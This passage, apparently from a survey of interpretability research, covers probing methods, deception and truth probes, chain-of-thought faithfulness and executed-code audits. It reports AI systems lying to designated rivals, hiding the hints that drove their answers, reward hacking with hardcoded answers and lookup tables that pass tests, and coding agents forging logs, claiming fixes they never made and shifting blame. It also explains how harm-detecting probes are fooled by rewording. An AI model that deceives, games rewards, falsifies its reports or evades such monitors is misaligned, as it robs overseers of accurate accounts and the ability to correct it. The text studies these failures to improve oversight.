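Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. In their setup, Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label takes almost no bits if the probe predicts it confidently and correctly, and one bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half.

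Bob doesn't start with Alice's trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of learning it. One way to do this, called the online code, works as follows:

1. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

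Suppose there are 800 match reports with two possible labels, and Alice sends the labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. If the pattern is easy to learn, the probe might give the correct labels a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 after that. Alice then sends about 100 + 15 + 15 + 30 = 160 bits. If the pattern is hard, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95 in the second, third and fourth blocks, and she sends about 100 + 100 + 147 + 30 = 377 bits. Both probes do equally well on the last block, so comparing their final accuracy would not show the difference.

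Voita and Titov applied this to the control task. On ELMo's embedding layer, their probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. They repeated the test with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. Their other method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, gave similar results.

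Alain and Bengio found that probes did well even on random, untrained layers of image networks. Description length also helps distinguish such layers from trained ones. On a version of ELMo with random weights above the embeddings, a probe for parts of speech reached 95.7% accuracy, close to the 97.8% for the trained model, but the online code was 294 kilobits long for the random version and 192 for the trained one.

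### Should probes be simple?

Both of these methods favour probes that find information easily. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

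I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a minimum for the information in the activation, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest minimum. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations contained an estimated 3.38 bits at least. A weaker probe with a loss of 1 bit would have given a minimum of only 2.61 bits.

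Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different activations, they also contain no less. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the interesting question is how easily a probe can extract the information, and that researchers had yet to define this ease properly. Description length is a good candidate for measuring it.

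Simple probes seem better than larger ones for explaining a model. As Alain and Bengio argued, a linear probe succeeds only where information is already easy to read, so it can show which layers made the information easy to read. A linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so when one fails, it is worth trying a larger probe.

### The ally and the rival

None of these methods helps when two properties coincide on all the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show how serious this problem can be.

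The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version it replies with one of two letters, and the prompt changes which letter stands for which value every time, so a probe can't rely on a particular letter. There are four possible situations:

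| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label. A researcher who wants a truth probe might fit it on these trials, but fitting a prescribed-answer probe there is the same calculation and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Accuracy, selectivity and description length can't reveal the problem on ally trials, because they depend only on the activations and the labels, which are the same for both probes.

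#### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

The rival trials separate the two labels. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth detector, the probe has

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the positive and negative cases swap places:

AUROC for prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁)

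In each pair, either one score is higher or the two are tied, and a tie counts as half in each formula. The two AUROCs therefore sum to 1. For example, suppose the probe scores two trials with a true bit of 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 at 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

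A truth probe that scores far below chance on rival trials also predicts the prescribed answer very well. We can't conclude from its score alone that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

#### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on this game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the truth from them.

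The second probe can't have succeeded just by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. Any linear score based on those two has the form a × answer + b × role + c. In the table, the scores of the two rows where the true bit is 1 add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores of the two rows where it is 0. The score therefore can't be higher in both rows of the first pair than in both rows of the second. The probe must have used something else, such as the bit itself.

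The ally-fitted probe isn't inverted in every model. Two other models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, learned to give rivals the same value whatever the bit was, and the ally-fitted probe had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on them. Even in models where it was inverted at the final layer, it often ranked the trials perfectly at earlier layers. The labels don't determine which property the probe follows, so researchers have to test for it.

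#### Refitted and frozen probes

A related problem arises when researchers compare prompts or versions of a model and fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and gave it 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu used one wording as the reference and refitted probes on the ally trials of the other 14. The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. It looked as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth.

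But most of the apparent change in the model came from refitting the probe. When Jayabahu fitted one probe on the reference wording and used it unchanged on the others, scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on new ally trials.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on both kinds of trial to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000 on that version, so reporting results from both frozen and refitted probes is safer than relying on either alone.

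#### What the experiment leaves open

In the main comparison, the probe fitted on both contexts had 700 examples, including labelled rival trials, while the ally-fitted probe had only about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so the results show that the truth was recoverable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The prompt also states the secret bit, so a perfect probe may be reading a copy that the model has carried forward rather than detecting what the model believes. In the version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe fitted on both contexts was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4, so the probe in the inferred version was probably reading something the model had worked out. But no model deceived rivals reliably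 in that version, and Jayabahu could not reproduce the near-zero score there.

Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the model uses the bit. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers won't have if nobody has caught their model lying.

#### Detecting the instruction or the lie

The same ambiguity can affect the best-known way of training deception probes. In the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the label records whether the model received an honest or a deceptive instruction. Jayabahu worked out how often this label agrees with "the model lied" on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

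agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

In the game, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the two labels agreed on about 78.5% of trials. If a model always obeys, the labels agree on every trial, and nobody can tell from the fitting data which one the probe has learned.

Jayabahu also inserted responses that named no value, so none of them was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings. A high score on the training task is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects lies. This doesn't overturn the original probe's results on insider trading, because those tests labelled what the model did.

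A model can also deceive without lying. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, if a user asks whether any field goal was short and the model answers that the longest was 27 yards, even a perfect truth probe would miss the deception because the answer is true.

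### Truth probes and negation

Similar problems appeared in ordinary sentences well before Jayabahu's game. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B, trained it on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts. The probe got 81–83% right, depending on the layer.

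Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is between the about 18% expected from a probe that ignored the negation and the about 50% expected from one that labelled every negated sentence false. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

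"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" argues that the difficulty goes deeper than negation. Researchers can only train a truth probe on statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements tend to have other things in common. They may also be commonly believed, easy to verify online or written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on such data but fail on the statements for which people most need a lie detector. Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require labels for controversial statements, which nobody can provide with confidence.

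#### Doing without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to avoid this by using no truth labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation and fits a probe that gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, minimising

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. A probe for truth does well by this measure, but so does a probe that gives 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to the rest. Levinstein and Herrmann mostly found probes of the second kind. At the last layer, their probe gave an average of 0.968 to statements and 0.035 to their negations, and its accuracy was 55%. They had normalised the two groups of activations separately to prevent this.

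Other researchers have had more success by adding the missing contrast to the training data, as Marks and Tegmark did with "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Jayabahu cites later work by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that depends on negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a truth probe can fail at negation, but they tested both of their methods on a single model, so their results don't establish that all truth probes do.

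### Malicious prompts

A false label matters more when developers use a probe to protect a system, for example by flagging harmful requests before a model answers them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using a set of harmless prompts and a set of malicious ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets.

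Most of the probes performed poorly on malicious prompts from other sets. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, they recognised between 0% and 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Training on a different collection raised this to between 10.5% and 30.5%. The HarmBench test used a fixed threshold and contained no harmless prompts, so these figures don't show whether the probes still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. If they did, a lower threshold would have helped. Even so, a filter using one of these probes at that threshold would have missed most of the harmful requests.

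To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It usually scored above 95% on prompts from the sets it was trained on, so doing well there didn't require understanding harm.

They then asked GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how malicious prompts are phrased. Some of the effect may come from odd wording, though, since they had asked for replacements that sounded like the original words and suggested, for example, turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

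The probes also reacted to vocabulary, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues tried probing earlier layers, using logistic regression or a small neural network, and testing models without instruction training, but the failures were much the same. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though the probes had picked up something else.

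### Choosing directions that transfer

Limiting which directions a probe can use may help if the model's activations contain the right information but the probe learns the wrong pattern. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios, then tested them on a model reporting on its insider trading, a model asked to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, and a model deliberately underperforming in tests.

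They found the 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the directions along which those activations varied most. Then, for each test, they used labelled examples from that test to select a small set of components that worked well on it. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. In the two difficult cases, a probe using an average of 14 or 15 components performed nearly as well as one trained on the test data, so a transferable signal did exist.

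This search isn't a practical remedy, because it needs labels from the situation where the probe is supposed to generalise. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model choose the components without them. It saw the eight examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest, described the difference and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice. These are the AUROCs:

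| Test | All activations | Chosen by the language model | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap for the insider trading report, (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706), but only 25% for deliberate underperformance, where an AUROC of 0.662 is still poor. On the remaining test, the probe trained on all activations already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

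The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which fits the idea that the probe had relied on features specific to role-playing. The method is promising, but Yoo and Skapars tested it with only one model and one training set, and they didn't check by ablation that the components carry the information their descriptions suggest.

Collecting a few real examples of the target behaviour may be more reliable, and Tyagi and Heimersheim showed that even a handful can train a useful probe if harmless examples are plentiful. Distribution shift is still a problem, though. When probes trained on 50 to 150 spam emails were tested on text messages, adding many more ordinary emails to the training data reduced the share of spam they caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 5.9 percentage points. Artificial examples can also be flawed, and some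 of the spam that GPT-4o mini wrote for the study was very repetitive. If a misaligned model were the only system able to produce more examples of its own misbehaviour, researchers would have no easy way to check them.

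## Does the executed code show how the model reached its answer?

If a model writes a program, Python runs it, and the surrounding software passes the result to the user unchanged, then the program necessarily produced the answer. But this doesn't establish that the program shows how the model worked the answer out.

Suppose a model answers the question about the field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards with one of these programs:

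```python
print(min([27, 21, 25]))
```

```python
print(21)
```

Both programs print 21, so both produced the answer. Only the first explains it, because a reader can see that the program takes the smallest of three distances. The second contains no distances to compare. The model had found the answer before it wrote that code, and the code doesn't show how the model found it.

Even the first program may not reflect the model's reasoning. The model might have reached 21 while reading the report and then written a sensible program that returns the same number. Either way, the code doesn't show how the model connected "shortest" with taking a minimum, or how it picked the right three numbers out of the report.

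Mistakes in those steps don't make the program crash. If the user had asked for the home team's shortest field goal, and the visitors had kicked the one from 21 yards, the right answer would be 25. The program would still run and print 21, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the model had overlooked the words "home team" or credited the kick to the wrong team.

Models often write some reasoning before the code, but that text isn't a reliable record of the missing steps either.

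### What written reasoning leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the options they chose and never mentioned the pattern.

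Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues documented cases where a model's written steps contained an error but its final answer was right. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model might write that the hypotenuse is 16, later use the correct value of 13 without comment, and give the right perimeter of 30. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33. Executed code always follows its own steps, so a program that sets the hypotenuse to 16 and never changes it will print a perimeter of 33.

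In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave the hinted answer, although they would often have chosen another without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, researchers also gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with 0.8 as an intermediate value and 4 as the answer. When the researchers examined its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced the 0.8 because it led to 4.

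These rates vary a lot between models and tests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) looked only at questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four other language models used as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

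Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models contradicting themselves. A model might argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each argument may look reasonable alone, but something other than the comparison must have influenced at least one of the answers.

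Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a record of what the model computed. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and it labeled 217 as relying on this assumption for their methods or safety claims.

### When a model needs its written steps

The best reply to this evidence is that a model can solve some long problems only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it writes the next token. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to perform well.

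In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the written steps affect the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, introduced an error into one step and deleted everything after it. The model then had to continue from the error. If it still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined the result.

These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, in per cent:

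| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Altered steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The model followed its written steps more closely on the benchmarks it found harder. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and arithmetic signs on GSM8K and altered claims stated in words on the other two benchmarks. They therefore also tested altered claims on GSM8K and altered numbers on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The altered claims led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, and the altered numbers in 64.5%.

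They attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8% to the type of error. This probably understates the effect of error type, because on that same arithmetic task, altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases and altered claims in less than a quarter.

The pattern also held for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason, which let fewer errors through overall. Jia and Mu say they measured whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. As the trigonometry example shows, a model can depend on a written step and have had an unstated reason for writing it.

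Problem difficulty may also explain an apparent conflict in earlier results. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models' reasoning seems less faithful, but also a finding that models' reliance on their written steps depends on the problem's demands and on training, not on size. A larger model can do more before it writes anything, so it depends less on the text when solving the same problem.

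Asking a model for better explanations doesn't seem to help much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary when classifying the sentiment of sentences. The model wrote more steps, but a measure of how necessary they were rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt raised the measure from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Classifying sentiment is easy for a model of this size, though, so the model may not have needed the steps at all.

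Executed code is better evidence of how the system solved a problem when the model couldn't have solved it alone. A model can find the smallest of three numbers without help, so `min([27, 21, 25])` may have played no part in how it first arrived at 21. A program that plans the shortest round trip through 20 cities is more likely to have produced the answer. Tong and colleagues found that models often failed to work out the results of their own correct programs, and in those cases the model probably didn't know the answer before Python returned it.

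### Training a model to reason in Prolog

Developers could try to train a model to reason in code. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. In the Prolog language, the programmer states facts and rules, and an engine derives the answer from them. Prolog programs appeal to auditors because they can check each fact against the question.

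The researchers used reinforcement learning on 1,750 school maths problems from GSM8K. For each problem, the model wrote several responses, each with some reasoning in prose followed by a Prolog program. Software ran the programs and scored the responses, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers compared four prompts:

- Base asked for brief reasoning and a program.
- Struct asked for step-by-step reasoning and a fixed code layout.
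- Declare required a named fact for every number in the problem.
- Reflect added an instruction to Struct to review the reasoning before writing the code.

They combined each prompt with three reward schemes. The first rewarded correct answers, valid-looking Prolog and the right format. The second also rewarded similarity to a reference program. The third added a reward for programs with more structure and cut that reward by 80% if the program simply stated a number as the answer. It also shifted the emphasis from format to correctness as training went on.

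Mellgren and colleagues measured auditability partly by structural validity. A program passes if it defines at least one fact or rule besides the final `solve` rule and contains at least one arithmetic constraint in curly brackets. The results below are for 375 other problems. The model could write up to 20 programs for each problem, and the software accepted the first that returned a number, right or wrong. All figures are percentages:

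| Prompt | Accuracy, first scheme | Valid structure, first scheme | Accuracy, third scheme | Valid structure, third scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.33 | 0.27 | 82.93 | 0.00 |
| Struct | 89.87 | 1.60 | 83.73 | 89.60 |
| Declare | 66.93 | 94.67 | 62.40 | 90.40 |
| Reflect | 88.53 | 1.33 | 87.73 | 91.47 |

The most accurate combination, Struct with the first scheme, almost never produced a structurally valid program. In one example, Louise has to bake 60 cakes and does so in stages. The model worked through seven steps in prose, concluded that 10 cakes were left, and wrote this:

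```prolog
solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

This is the Prolog version of `print(21)`. Mellgren and colleagues call it reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. They wanted the model to reason in Prolog, but the first reward scheme gave the same reward for a correct answer that the model had already worked out in prose.

#### How large is the trade-off?

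Mellgren and colleagues conclude that developers have to trade accuracy against auditability. They support this by crediting the third reward scheme with raising structural validity from 49.60% to 94.67% under the Declare prompt. But their results table shows that both figures come from the first scheme, where the model had one try for the lower figure and up to 20 for the higher. Compared with the first scheme, the third lowered validity under this prompt, to 42.40% with one try and 90.40% with up to 20.

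Under Struct and Reflect, the third scheme raised validity from below 2% to about 90%. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points under Struct but by only 0.8 under Reflect, which is 3 problems out of 375. With a single try, the drops were 21.1 and 2.4 points. The loss of accuracy that comes with getting structured programs therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Declare had low accuracy with all three schemes, so its poor results probably come more from the prompt than from rewarding structure.

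The Base results aren't good evidence of reward hacking either. That prompt included a template in which the program simply sets X to the "final numeric answer", so a model that did this was following instructions.

Structural validity is also a crude measure of auditability. This program would pass, although it computes nothing:

```prolog
field_goal(27).
solve(X) :- {X = 21}.
```

The opposite mistake is possible too. In another example from the paper, Michael has 36 pets, of which 25% are dogs, 50% are cats and the rest are bunnies. The model's final program was

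```prolog
solve(X) :- {X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}.
```

An auditor can check this line in seconds, but it would fail the test because it defines only `solve`. A validity of 1.60% therefore doesn't mean that 98.40% of the programs just stated an answer. Mellgren and colleagues read logs and found that the model did its intermediate reasoning in prose, but they don't report how often.

A well-structured program doesn't prove that the model reasoned in Prolog, either. In an example from the Declare prompt, Walter works five days a week for four hours a day at $5 an hour and saves three-quarters of the pay for school. The program states each number as a fact and multiplies them, which is what an auditor would want. But the prose above it already gives the calculated weekly pay of $100, leaving only the last multiplication. The program repeats the whole calculation, so it explains how Prolog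 reached the answer without showing that the model relied on the program.

### Running the steps without the question

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes testing written steps by executing them, even when they are in ordinary language. The model describes its solution as a list of operations, without intermediate results or the final answer. A separate executor then tries to carry out the list without seeing the question. In the executor, GPT-4o-mini interprets the steps, and conventional tools do the arithmetic and matching. For the field goals, the list might be "Take the distances 27, 21 and 25" and "Return the smallest".

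Yang's main score is the share of originally correct answers that the executor also gets right:

consistency = problems correct both times / problems correct originally

With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 186 of 200 GSM8K problems, and the executor got 182 of those right from the steps alone, for a consistency of 97.8%. The averages over four prompting methods were:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
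|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.2 | 98.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 44.9 | 94.9 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 70.0 | 85.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 24.0 | 38.5 |

The score on HotpotQA is low because the executor can't carry out a step such as "Find where the film's director was born" without the relevant fact, even if the step is sensible. The score is also based on few answers, because the model got only 30 to 64 of the 200 questions right, depending on the prompt.

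Consistency varied widely with the prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was 95.8% with ordinary chain of thought but 45.7% with a method that asks the model to plan first. A low average may therefore reflect how a prompt makes the model write down its steps. Newer models did well on the four benchmarks where Yang tested them, with Qwen3.5-35B reaching 100% on BIG-Bench Hard.

#### Complete but not necessarily faithful

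Blind execution tests whether an explanation includes everything needed to reach the answer. It doesn't test whether the model followed the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 would pass, because an executor could follow the school method and get 95, even though the model hadn't used that method.

Yang also compares the executor's result with the correct answer rather than the model's answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers 27 because it takes the first distance in the list, and its explanation describes that step. The explanation is faithful, but it would fail the test because the executor would also get 27. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this problem when they argued against using correct answers to judge faithfulness.

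The cases where only the executor is right may be more revealing. GPT-4.1-nano got 65 of the 200 problems from BIG-Bench Hard wrong, and the executor got 16 of those right from the model's own steps. Some of those 16 may be luck. In the others, the model wrote a correct procedure but gave an answer that didn't follow from it.

Jia and colleagues use three terms that help to pin down what blind execution leaves out. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer:

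- Sufficiency: C determines A, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once C is known, P gives no further information about A, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Blind execution comes closest to testing sufficiency. If C fully determines A, completeness follows, because P has no uncertainty left to reduce. Testing necessity requires changing the steps and running the model again, as Jia and Mu did.

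Executed code has all three properties if the user receives Python's result unchanged: the program determines the answer, the prompt can affect the answer only through the program, and changing the program changes the result. But `print(21)` has them too, so an auditor still has to read the program to find out whether it calculates the answer or only prints a value the model wrote into it.

Reading the code can show that the model's written reasoning is misleading. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests that the models could see. They looked for cases where the reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug but the code contains a lookup table that lists the right output for each visible test. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the model had fixed the program, but the lookup table is easy to spot in the code. The researchers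 also tried several changes to training that discourage the model from going straight from the prompt to the answer, and these made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

### Code runs that never happened

An agent usually reads the output of its code and then writes the final answer itself, so the answer may not have come from the code, and the code may not have run at all.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which classifies failures of coding assistants, counts 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In another 53, the agent forged evidence, such as terminal logs or data. One agent repeatedly said that it had undone an unauthorised configuration change when it hadn't. Another caused a crash and then made up a history of code changes that shifted the blame. These counts don't measure how common the problem is,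 because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports how often agents in one system fabricated tool results. Thirteen agents had to use simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. A run counted as fabricated if the agent reported a tool result without having received output from any tool. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The rule for counting fabrication misses about a third of the cases that language-model judges flag, so the true rates are probably higher.

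The agents' harness caused much of the problem. If a model requested a tool and wrote its final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without calling the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which one of the commercial models called no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The rates therefore can't be applied to other systems, and most of the models are now old.

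None of those tools ran code, but a smaller test included a real Python interpreter, web search, a calculator and file access. Four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks each. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 11.6% of runs with the real tools and 13.8% with simulated ones. Gurram doesn't report how many of these runs involved code.

Gurram also tested whether agents' answers depend on their tools when the tools do run. In one version of each task, the software secretly changed a detail in the agent's first request, for example by replacing London with Manchester. In the 376 cases where the altered request ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents usually relied on the tool's output and rarely detected that it was about the wrong thing.

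Researchers could test a code-writing agent in the same way, by changing the interpreter's output from 21 to 23. If the agent then answers 23, the run determined its answer. If it still answers 21, the answer didn't come from the run, and the agent may have read the distances itself or noticed that no field goal was 23 yards long.

#### Why asking the model isn't enough

Asking an agent whether it ran the code is a poor check. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with invented cases. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

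When a transformer explains its answer, its attention heads can read keys and values that it computed while writing the answer. Sarkar is right that the explanation is just more output, but goes too far in arguing that it can't reflect how the model produced the answer because the model has no access to that process. Mayne and colleagues also found that models' explanations of their own answers contain some information that other models' explanations lack. But nothing makes a model use the information it has about its earlier computation or report it accurately.

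A log that the harness writes is much better evidence, because the model can't invent entries in it. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a log while a model writes, tests and repairs a program. Each time a repair changes a piece of code, the system stores the old version, the test that failed and the exact error message, which it takes directly from the software that runs the tests. In trials on 30 programming tasks, an average of 30% of the pieces of code had at least one such record.

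If the field goal program first crashed on a match without field goals, an auditor could see that failure next to the line that now handles an empty list. TraceCoder also stores the model's explanation of what was wrong and how it planned to fix it. This explanation is still the model's own account, so it needs the same checks as any other chain of thought.

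## Which explanation is useful for which purpose?

After the model answered 21, the company that runs it might want to know whether to let the answer through, a football fan whether to believe it, and a researcher how the network found the smallest distance. The researcher clearly needs a faithful explanation, but people disagree about whether the company and the fan need one.

### Faithful or useful?

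On one view, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that false but convincing explanations give people unfounded confidence in AI. Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who mistakes a persuasive explanation for the model's reasoning, has this kind of confidence.

In the personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two more reasons to value faithfulness. First, a model that behaves well and one that only pretends to may produce the same outputs, so researchers have to look inside to tell them apart. Second, a fix can stop working without warning if nobody knows why it worked. Gao compares making such a fix to switching software settings on and off until the problem goes away.

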